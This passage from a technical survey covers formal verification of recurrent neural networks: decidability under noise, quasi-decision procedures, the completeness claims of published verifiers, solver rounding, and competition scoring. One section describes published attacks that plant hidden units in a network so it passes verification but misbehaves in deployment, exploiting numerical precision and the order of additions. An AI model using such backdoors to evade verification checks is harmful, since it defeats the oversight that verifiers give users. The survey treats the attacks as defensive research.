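This definition also makes some easy instances borderline. If the toy network h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + x(t)) receives only zeros, its state stays at 0 and never reaches 16, as the invariant {0} proves. But noise that adds 0.001 at every step brings the state to 16 after 16,000 steps, so the box search never finishes. Fränzle calls the cases on which his method may fail pathological and practically uninteresting. That is doubtful for recurrent networks, because a unit that holds its value is an ordinary way to store information.

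Noise alone does not make reachability decidable. For any Turing machine, Asarin and Bouajjani construct a map that simulates it and has one extra coordinate, which starts at 2 and never changes without noise. Noise can lower this coordinate by almost ε per step, so after roughly 1/ε steps it can reach 1, and from there the map jumps to the target. If the machine halts, the simulation stops, and for small enough ε it stops before the coordinate reaches 1. The target is therefore reachable at every noise level exactly when the machine runs forever. Asarin and Bouajjani also contrast their positive result with Thomas Henzinger's finding that reachability stays undecidable for hybrid systems under a slightly different definition of perturbed trajectories.

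### Perturbing the formula

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, perturb the inequalities in a formula instead of the system. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and the algorithm always finishes, returning either that the formula is true or that it becomes false when every inequality has to hold by a margin of δ. When both answers are correct, it may return either.

The algorithm turns the formula into one number α by replacing "and" and "for all" with a minimum, and "or" and "there is" with a maximum. If α is positive, the formula is true, and if α is below δ, the stricter formula is false. The algorithm computes α to within about δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2, which is enough to establish either that the formula is true or that the stricter formula is false.

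For the claim that the averaging unit is below 1 after exactly k steps, α is 2^(−k). With δ = 0.01, the algorithm must return "true" up to k = 6, where α is about 0.016. From k = 7 onwards, α is below 0.01, so either answer is allowed.

The method covers every function that a program can compute to any accuracy, including tanh. It therefore gives an approximate verdict at a fixed sequence length, where it is an open question whether exact verification is decidable. Franek and colleagues note that a δ-decision algorithm yields a quasi-decision procedure if one can run it on both a formula and its negation. The tolerance must then shrink each round until one of the two runs returns "true".

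But a formula of this kind has a fixed number of variables, each ranging over a bounded interval, so one formula cannot directly describe inputs of every length. Gao and colleagues show that, for some computable functions, even robust formulas are undecidable if they have an unbounded variable.

Later work on differential equations has a similar restriction. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that proof search can decide every robust safety property up to a time limit T. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) gives a δ-decision algorithm for robust safety over a similar time interval. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) proves completeness for claims that a hybrid system can reach a target, without the kind of oracle that Cook's relative completeness needs.

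### Networks that forget

A verifier can ignore very long sequences if the network forgets old inputs at a known rate. Assume the following:

- If two copies of the network receive the same input, the distance between their states shrinks at least by a factor r, with r below 1.
- All states lie in a set of diameter D.
- The output is a single number that changes at most L times as fast as the state.
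- The set X of allowed inputs is the same at every step, and it is closed and bounded.

Let m(k) be the largest output over all sequences of length up to k, and let M be the least upper bound on the outputs over all lengths. Then

M ≤ m(k) + L·D·r^k.

The proof compares two runs over the last k inputs of any sequence of length t greater than k. These inputs form an allowed sequence on their own, because every step has the same constraint. One run starts from the state that the full sequence had reached before them, and the other starts from h(0). Their states are at most D apart at the beginning and at most D·r^k apart at the end, so their outputs differ by at most L·D·r^k. The second run has length k, so its output is at most m(k).

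This gives an algorithm for the property "the output always stays below c". For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Compute m(k) with a verifier that is complete at a fixed length.
2. If m(k) ≥ c, return "violated".
3. If m(k) + L·D·r^k < c, return "holds".

If M is above c, some sequence exceeds c and step 2 finds it. If M is below c, step 3 succeeds as soon as L·D·r^k is smaller than the margin c − M. If M equals c and some sequence reaches it, step 2 finds that sequence too. The algorithm therefore runs forever exactly when the outputs come arbitrarily close to c but never reach it, in which case the property is true with no margin.

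If a user knows the margin, the required k follows from L, D and r. The table gives it for L·D = 2.

| Shrinking factor r | Margin 0.01 | Margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 528 | 757 |
| 0.999 | 5,296 | 7,598 |

For such networks, a margin in the output also protects against noise at every step. Noise of size ε displaces the state by at most ε + r·ε + r²·ε + …, which is ε/(1 − r), as long as the noisy states stay where the step shrinks distances. A property with margin μ therefore still holds under any noise below μ·(1 − r)/L. With L = 1, r = 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, this bound is 0.0001.

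The averaging unit has r = 1/2 and L = D = 1, so at every k the bound is

m(k) + L·D·r^k = 1 − 2^(−k) + 2^(−k) = 1.

Step 3 needs a bound below 1, so the algorithm never confirms that the unit stays below 1. If the property were "the state never exceeds 1", a bound of exactly 1 would be enough and the algorithm could stop at k = 1. This depends on the bound being exact. With only the information that the states lie between 0 and 2, a verifier would use D = 2 and get 1 + 2^(−k), which is above 1 for every k.

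A version of the algorithm also works for tanh networks. It can compute m(k) to any accuracy, so it returns "violated" when m(k) is certainly above c and "holds" when the bound is certainly below c. This version also runs forever if some sequence reaches c exactly and none exceeds it.

### Borderline cases that no algorithm can settle

A better algorithm could settle the case of the averaging unit, whose invariant 0 ≤ h < 1 is easy to check. But no algorithm can settle every borderline case, even for networks that halve distances at every step. This follows from the undecidability of the two-dictionary problem that Bollig uses, which is to decide whether some word has the same translation in both dictionaries.

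Let the state be the pair of numbers A1 and A2 that encode the two translations, and let the output be −|A1 − A2|. Reading one bit of a translation halves any difference in the number that encodes it. Every letter contributes at least one bit to each translation, so r is at most 1/2. ReLU units can compute the update and the output. The output reaches 0 exactly when the two translations agree, so "the output always stays below 0" is undecidable for these networks. The algorithm above settles every case except those where A1 and A2 come arbitrarily close without ever being equal.

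### Random noise

The noise that Asarin and Bouajjani study can move the state in the worst possible direction, and their theorems take its size to zero. Other researchers fix a noise distribution and study what the network can still compute. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, show that with arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise, discrete-time analog systems, including neural networks, can recognise only regular languages, the sets of words that a finite automaton can accept.

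Gaussian and other common noise reduces the computational power of recurrent networks further. *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution* (Maass and Sontag, 1999) shows that recurrent networks with such noise cannot recognise all regular languages. For example, they cannot recognise the set of words that begin with 0, which a finite automaton with three states can recognise.

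To see why, suppose that at each step, with probability at least β, the noise moves the network to a random state that does not depend on the previous one. After k more steps, the probability that the first symbol still has influence is at most (1 − β)^k. With β = 0.01, this falls below 0.5 per cent after 528 steps. The network then accepts two long words that differ only in their first symbol with almost the same probability, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. The factor 1 − β plays the same role as r in the earlier argument.

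These results rule out the stack construction for noisy networks, but they do not provide a verifier for unbounded safety. If Gaussian noise affects the averaging unit's state at every step, the unit eventually exceeds any limit with probability 1. A useful claim about such a network would have to bound the probability of a forbidden output within a given time.

### Networks with long memory

The assumption that distances shrink seriously limits what a network can remember. Suppose the output has to differ by at least 0.5 depending on an input from K steps earlier. Then L·D·r^K must be at least 0.5. With L·D = 2 and K = 1,000, r must be at least 0.9986, and proving a property with a margin of 0.01 takes a horizon of at least 3,822 steps. With the same L·D, output difference and margin, the horizon is at least 3.8 times K for any K. The fastest exact method of Hosseini and colleagues needed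 minutes for ten steps.

Some networks do not always shrink the distance between states, however distance is measured. For example, a unit that switches on and stays on, h(t) = min(1, h(t−1) + x(t)), keeps both 0 and 1 unchanged when the input is 0, so these two states get no closer. Counters have the same problem, and so do LSTMs and ReLU Elman networks that count. The algorithm has no valid r for these networks, although the property may be robust or even easy to prove with an invariant.

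The assumption can at least be checked for some networks. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so r can be the largest factor by which the weight matrix W stretches any vector. If r is below 1, h(0) = 0, and one step from the zero state leads to a vector of length at most R, then all states have length at most R/(1 − r), so the diameter D is at most 2R/(1 − r). With r = 0.99 and R = 1, this allows D = 200, and the horizon for L = 1 and a margin of 0.01 rises to 986.

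The check can fail even for a network that forgets its old state. If one unit stores the latest input and another stores ten times the first unit's previous value, a single step can multiply the distance between two states by ten, but after two steps nothing of the old state is left. Applying the argument to two steps at a time solves this problem.

The condition on the inputs can fail too. In a robustness query around a recorded voice sample, the input at each step can vary within a small range around its recorded value, so discarding the first inputs may leave a sequence that the query does not allow. The verifier would then have to consider the last k steps from every state in the set of diameter D, at each position in the recording.

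### Recognising a borderline case

Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, defends quasi-decision procedures on the grounds that engineers usually design systems to be robust. This argument is weaker for trained networks, because ordinary training does not guarantee a margin for a property specified after training. Users can also create borderline cases by searching for the largest input range on which a property holds, because each successful round makes the margin smaller. At r = 0.99, each halving of the margin adds about 69 steps to the horizon.

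No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary instance is borderline. Suppose a network simulates a Turing machine, and the property to verify is that its halt unit stays below 1/2. If the machine halts, the property fails, and it still fails under small enough noise, so the instance is robust. An algorithm that recognised borderline instances would therefore solve the halting problem. The answer "borderline" would mean that the machine never halts, and the answer "robust" would mean that a quasi-decision procedure could settle whether it does. For the same reason, no computable time limit is long enough for a quasi-decision procedure to settle every robust instance, since running past the limit would prove that the machine never halts. Gao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for formulas, that if truth is undecidable for a class of bounded formulas, so is δ-robustness.

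For networks that forget, if the algorithm has not stopped after round k, then M is within L·D·r^k of the limit c. With r = 0.5 and L·D = 2, if the algorithm is still running after 20 rounds, the property holds or fails by less than two millionths.

A user can therefore fix a tolerance δ and stop at the first k for which L·D·r^k is below δ. If the algorithm has not returned a verdict on the original limit by then, it has found a sequence whose output exceeds c − δ, which proves that a limit of c − δ would fail. The method of Gao and colleagues gives the same kind of guarantee, but here it covers sequences of every length. For the averaging unit with δ = 0.01, this takes seven steps. Seven ones bring the state to about 0.992, so a limit of 0.99 would fail.

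## Judging a verifier's claim to be complete

A claim that a verifier is complete is a promise about every instance in some class, so nobody can check it until both the class and the promise are clear. For a recurrent network, the claim has to settle eight things:

- the network class, because replacing ReLU units with tanh units is enough to turn fixed-length verification from a decidable problem into an open one;
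- the number system, which may be exact arithmetic on rational numbers or a specific number format with its rounding rule and order of operations;
- the input set, including the starting states and whether the same limits apply at every step;
- the class of properties, such as "the output always stays below c" or "the output eventually reaches c", with strict or non-strict inequalities;
- the horizon, if there is one, and whether a query covers all lengths up to it or only that exact length;
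- the template, if the method looks for invariants of a fixed form;
- the answers that the verifier can return, and what each one means;
- whether a time limit or a cap on the search depth is part of the method.

The answer "false" means "violated" in RNSVerify but only "not proved" in the invariant searches of Jacoby and colleagues and of Hosseini and Lomuscio, a difference that is easy to overlook.

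Time limits matter because a completeness theorem allows the verifier any finite amount of time. In an image classification example from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, which can carry out complete verification, on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It returned no verdict on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent, and on one of the six networks the share was 14.33 per cent. The verifier is therefore incomplete with a 1,000-second limit, though the algorithm may be complete without one.

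No verifier is complete in the decision sense for all ReLU recurrent networks with rational weights when arithmetic is exact and the property covers all lengths, so any claim of such completeness is false whatever the experiments show. For a smaller class, a single "unknown" on an instance in the class refutes the claim. Benchmarks cannot confirm it, because a verifier could solve all 3,373 instances in the competition's regular track and still fail on another network in the class.

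### Published claims for recurrent networks

The table applies these conditions to four papers. "Decision sense" in the last column assumes piecewise-linear networks and environments, exact arithmetic and no time limit.

| Method | Authors' claim | Properties | Possible answers | In what sense complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNSVerify, by Akintunde and colleagues | Sound and complete | Bounded | Holds, violated | Decision sense, up to the chosen horizon |
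| Hosseini and Lomuscio, bounded method | Sound and complete | Bounded | Holds, violated | Decision sense, up to the chosen horizon |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, unbounded method | Sound | "Always", all lengths | Holds, not proved | None |
| RnnVerify, by Jacoby and colleagues | Sound | All lengths up to a chosen maximum | Holds, not proved | Template-complete for one layer with fixed input ranges, but not for whole networks |
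| Hosseini and colleagues, interval bounds | Sound, incomplete | Bounded | Holds, unknown | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues, exact constraints | Sound and complete | Bounded | Holds, violated | Decision sense, up to the chosen horizon |
| Hosseini and colleagues, loop search | Complete | "Eventually", no horizon | Violated, unknown | No false alarms, and only after a repair |
| Hosseini and colleagues, invariant search | No completeness claim | "Always", all lengths | Holds, violated, unknown | Finds every violation up to its depth limit |

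Most of these claims are accurate as first written, and become overstatements when somebody repeats them without the word "bounded". Even so, a reader should compare each claim with the published algorithm. For example, Jacoby and colleagues write in their introduction that RnnVerify's process can end with a counterexample. But the query it solves also allows behaviours that the network doesn't have, so a solution may not correspond to any run of the network.

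The bounded algorithm that Hosseini and Lomuscio print has a more serious problem, because it starts from the set C of safe states instead of the system's starting states. Suppose that the state starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step, and the property is "after one step the state is below 2". The property is true, since the state is then 1. The printed algorithm starts from all states below 2, finds that some of them lead to states above 2, and returns "False". It can also wrongly return "True". If the state starts at 5 and never changes, the property is false, but the algorithm finds that every state below 2 stays below 2.

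This is probably a slip, since the paper defines a set of starting states that the algorithm never uses. The algorithm should start from that set, and the agent's observations should come from the current states, not from C. The encoding must also keep each action paired with the state that led to it. With these corrections, the claim of completeness up to a horizon is right.

### A loop search called complete

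An "always" property fails as soon as a run reaches one forbidden state. An "eventually" property, such as "the pendulum eventually reaches an upright position", fails only if some run avoids the goal forever. A finite piece of a run normally cannot show that, but it can if the run returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. What can happen next depends only on the current state, so the run can repeat that loop forever.

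Hosseini and colleagues use this idea to refute "eventually" properties. A state here consists of the environment's state and the agents' hidden states. Their search works as follows:

1. Collect the starting states that do not meet the goal.
2. Compute all states that can follow these in one step, and keep those that do not meet the goal.
3. Compare this set with each earlier set, and return "False" if they have a state in common.
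4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a chosen depth, and then return "Unknown".

They call the algorithm complete because it returns "False" only if a loop exists. This is the program-analysis sense of the word, in which a complete tool raises no false alarms. They apply it consistently, warning that the search must not use interval bounds, which can cause a wrong "False".

The search is not complete in the decision sense. It is not proof-complete, because it never returns "holds", and it is not refutation-complete, because it can miss a violation without a loop. For example, if the averaging unit receives the input 1 at every step, its state over the real numbers is 1 − 2^(−t) after t steps, so the property "the state eventually reaches 1" fails. These states are all different, so there is no loop, and the search returns "Unknown" at every depth.

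The printed test can even raise false alarms, because it checks whether the sets of states at two different times overlap, and a state in both sets may come from two different runs. Suppose the state starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1/2 at each step, and the goal is to reach 10. Every run gets there within 20 steps. But the states after one step fill the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which overlaps the starting interval. The algorithm then returns "False", although no run visits a state twice.

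A single starting state does not solve the problem if the environment allows more than one move. If the state starts at 0 and can grow by 1 or 2 at each step, it can be 2 after one step or after two, and the algorithm again reports a loop that does not exist. The printed test is reliable when there is only one possible run.

The fix is to require that a single run visit the same state twice. The exact encoding already has variables for the state at every step of a run, so the solver only needs extra equations that set the state at step s equal to the state at step t. A search to depth 20 has 210 pairs of steps to try. The starting position in the pendulum experiment is uncertain, so its "violated" verdicts are reliable only if the implementation makes this stricter check. These queries were also slow, taking between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for the network with 20 recurrent units. For the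 network with two layers of 10 units, three of the four queries reached the limit of 10,000 seconds.

Hosseini and colleagues prove "eventually" properties by unrolling the system and showing that every run reaches the goal within k steps. This method can fail to prove a true property, because there may be no single k that works for every run. Suppose the state starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and doubles at each step, and the goal is a state that is either 0 or at least 10. Every run reaches the goal, but a run that starts at 2^(−n) takes n + 4 steps. Their framework also fails to refute some false "eventually" properties.

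With fixed-width arithmetic, every infinite run eventually repeats a state, so the repaired search finds every violation if its depth limit is at least the number of states. Rounding can also change whether a property holds. In double precision, the averaging unit with constant input 1 reaches 1 at step 54, so the "eventually" property holds for the program even though it fails over the real numbers.

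### Rounding in the solver and in the deployed network

A completeness proof over the real numbers assumes that the network and the solver both compute exactly. In practice, both round, usually in different ways. Solver errors can make a verdict wrong for the exact network. Even if the verdict is right for that network, rounding in deployment can make it wrong for the running program.

Solver errors can grow with the length of the sequence. The unit h(t) = max(0, 2·h(t−1)) stays at 0 if it starts there. If a solver accepts an error of one millionth in each equation, it can accept the values 0.000001, 0.000003, 0.000007 and so on, each one millionth more than twice the last. By step 20 the value is about 1.05, so the solver may report that the state exceeds 1.

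The 0-or-1 variable that marks a ReLU unit as "off" or "on" also has a tolerance. By default, Gurobi treats a value of at most 0.00001 as 0, so an "off" unit with upper bound U may output up to 0.00001·U. In the toy network with inputs up to 3, U is 3t at step t, so an "off" unit may output 0.03 at step 1,000.

In 2021, researchers showed that an attacker can exploit such gaps. Dániel Zombori and colleagues misled verifiers by inserting extra units into an existing network to trigger numerical errors in the MILP solver. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited the difference between verification and deployment. Szász and colleagues note that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

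The attacks by Szász and colleagues can also exploit the order of additions. In double precision, 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 is 2 if the program adds from left to right. If it starts with 2^53, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right in interval arithmetic does no rounding, so it computes the interval from 2 to 2 and misses the 0. Szász and colleagues prove that, for any fixed IEEE 754 rounding mode, interval arithmetic with one order of additions can miss a result that another order produces. Sorting the numbers by size or by absolute value does not avoid this.

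The experiments used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits robustly, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. Small detector units added to the network compute sums of this kind and change its predictions if the result indicates a particular environment. The network's accuracy is 98.11 per cent with its original behaviour and 0.11 per cent with the altered behaviour.

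One experiment tested verifiers on five purpose-built networks, two that react to the number format and three that react to the order of additions. The order-sensitive networks ran in eight environments, combining two software libraries, CPU and GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Ten verifier set-ups, including several that claim to be sound and complete, then checked the networks on 100 test images. A set-up passed if it never certified an image as robust.

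| Network reacts to | Environments in which the altered behaviour appeared | Verifier set-ups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit for one network, 64-bit for the other | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy for verifiers (Order1) | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder (Order2) | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest (Order3) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The batch size alone could change the result. With PyTorch on a GPU, the Order1 network had 0.11 per cent accuracy on single images and 98.11 per cent on batches of ten. Szász and colleagues attribute four successes on Order2 to luck, since the set-ups happened to compute wider intervals or use a different order. On the older network by Zombori and colleagues, three of the eight set-ups that produced a result failed.

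One objection to the Order3 result is that the altered behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that it is very hard to list all the orders a complex environment may use, so a sound verifier should cover them all. This is a reasonable requirement for a network that may run anywhere, but it is stricter than necessary for one that runs on a single known device. The experiments also use weights designed to cause trouble, so they show that the guarantee is missing but not how often ordinary networks are affected.

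### Conflicting verdicts in competitions

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers answer the same queries on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues, 2026). A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing.

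The organisers usually do not know the right verdicts in advance. If tools disagree, a "violated" verdict counts as correct only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A wrong "holds" is therefore not penalised if no tool finds a counterexample. The choice of benchmarks can make this more likely. For one set of queries about vision transformers, the proposers removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

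Two benchmarks test verifiers on queries built to have known answers. SAT ReLU consists of networks translated from 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution. A verifier should find a violation exactly when the formula has a solution, so the benchmark can expose both missed violations and false alarms. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that common attack methods struggle to find, so it tests for wrong "holds" verdicts.

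Numerical tolerances created another kind of conflict. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. A property could therefore hold exactly and still have an accepted counterexample, so opposite verdicts on the same query could both count as correct.

In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input constraints exactly, and the organisers computed its output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample also proved that any "holds" verdict on that query was wrong. If the output fell short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but tools that returned "holds" kept theirs, so opposite verdicts could both earn points.

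The averaging unit would fall into this category. Suppose the property to verify is that its state is below 1 after exactly 14 steps. Fourteen inputs of 1 bring the state to about 0.99994, so the sequence would count as a counterexample within the tolerance, although the property holds. Ladner and colleagues call their rule a compromise and acknowledge that the classification of cases very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the computation.

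A tool's "holds" verdict may also mean something weaker than a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and optimisation. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, a verdict its author calls "high-confidence but unsound".

The competition provides only indirect evidence about recurrent networks, because the overview of its benchmarks lists no recurrent architecture. The closest match is cersyve, a benchmark of control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must determine whether the system always stays within a learned set of safe states. This is the one-step check behind an inductive invariant, so one wrong "holds" could invalidate a safety proof that covers every sequence length.

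### Remedies and their limits

If a "violated" verdict comes with an input sequence, the user can easily check it by running the deployed network on that sequence. For the unit that stays at 0, this would immediately reveal the solver's mistake. A "holds" verdict needs a different kind of check.

Exact arithmetic removes the solver's rounding errors and tolerances. It can be slow, partly because the numbers get longer with each step. With double-precision weights, an exact hidden state after T steps can need roughly 53·T binary digits, or more if the weights differ greatly in size. Szász and colleagues point out that the verdict then applies to the ideal network, not the deployed one, unless the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too.

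With a proof certificate, the user does not have to trust the solver. The solver returns "holds" together with a proof that a much simpler program can check in exact arithmetic. Take the toy network with inputs up to 3 and the property "the output stays below 16 after five steps". A certificate can split the problem into six cases:

- If all five units are on, the output is the sum of five inputs. Adding the five limits gives at most 15, which contradicts an output of 16 or more.
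- If the last unit that is off is at step s, the output is the sum of the 5 − s later inputs, which is at most 3·(5 − s). This is at most 12, so it also contradicts an output of 16 or more.

A certificate generally lists, for each case in the proof, the multiples of the inequalities that produce a contradiction. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each one ends in a contradiction. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz described such proofs in 2022 for Marabou, the solver that RnnVerify uses. For a recurrent network, an invariant and a certificate for its one-step check together prove a property for every length.

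Each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so certificates can become very large. They also start from inequalities already derived from the network and the property, so checking a certificate cannot detect that the solver read the wrong property. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's older format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so tools used their own parsers and accepted slightly different versions of the format. The newer version has a formal grammar and shared parsers, which reduces the risk of misreading a property.

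Certificates are especially useful when few people have studied the solver's code. Over two months, an AI coding tool wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that took second place in 2026. Its developers call vibecheck a decision procedure.

Certificates protect soundness but cannot restore completeness. If a solver's tolerance leads it to the wrong verdict, the check fails and the user gets "unknown". At horizon 20, for example, a solver may report that the averaging unit reaches 1. Running the unit on the suggested inputs shows that they do not make it reach 1, but does not rule out another sequence that would.

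The remaining option is to verify the deployed arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for a deterministic program if the verifier follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This method is still incomplete, since the intervals can be too wide to prove a property that holds. Software verifiers and exhaustive search can in principle decide exactly whether a property holds, but they handle only small networks. The verdict also applies only to one environment, so a new library version or a different batch size may invalidate it.

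A verifier can avoid this dependence by allowing for every order. A standard result is that the computed sum of n numbers in double precision, in any order, differs from the exact sum by at most (n − 1)·2^(−53) times the sum of their absolute values. For 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53, this bound is about 6. The exact sum is 2, so the verifier would allow any result from about −4 to 8, which includes the 0 that interval arithmetic missed. It would probably return "unknown" on a network built around such a sum, but it would not wrongly certify the network.

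For recurrent networks, an error bound for one step can be enough for sequences of any length. If each step of the averaging unit has an error of at most ε, whatever its cause, the set of states up to 1 + 2ε is an invariant, because the average of 1 + 2ε and 1 is 1 + ε, and the error adds at most ε. With a limit of 1.01, this proves the property for any ε below 0.005. Fixed-point arithmetic suits this approach because its rounding error is bounded, as Szász and colleagues note. With a limit of exactly 1, the argument works only if ε is 0.

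### Three claims restated

The claim "RNSVerify is a sound and complete verifier for recurrent networks" leaves out the horizon, the environment and the arithmetic. An accurate version would be that, for a ReLU recurrent agent in an environment with piecewise-linear rules, RNSVerify's method always reaches the correct verdict on a property with a fixed horizon, provided that the solver is exact, the copying units are linear and there is no time limit.

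For piecewise-linear systems and exact arithmetic, the loop search by Hosseini and colleagues, which follows a single run, returns "violated" only if an "eventually" property fails. It never returns "holds", and it misses violations that involve no loop, so a summary that calls it "complete for unbounded properties" would be inaccurate.

A claim that RnnVerify's MILP solver finds an invariant or correctly reports that none exists needs to include the invariant template and the conditions. For one recurrent layer whose inputs have fixed ranges, and up to a chosen maximum length, an exact solver finds inductive bounds that are linear in time or proves that none exist. If none exist, the property may still hold, and a different kind of invariant may prove it.
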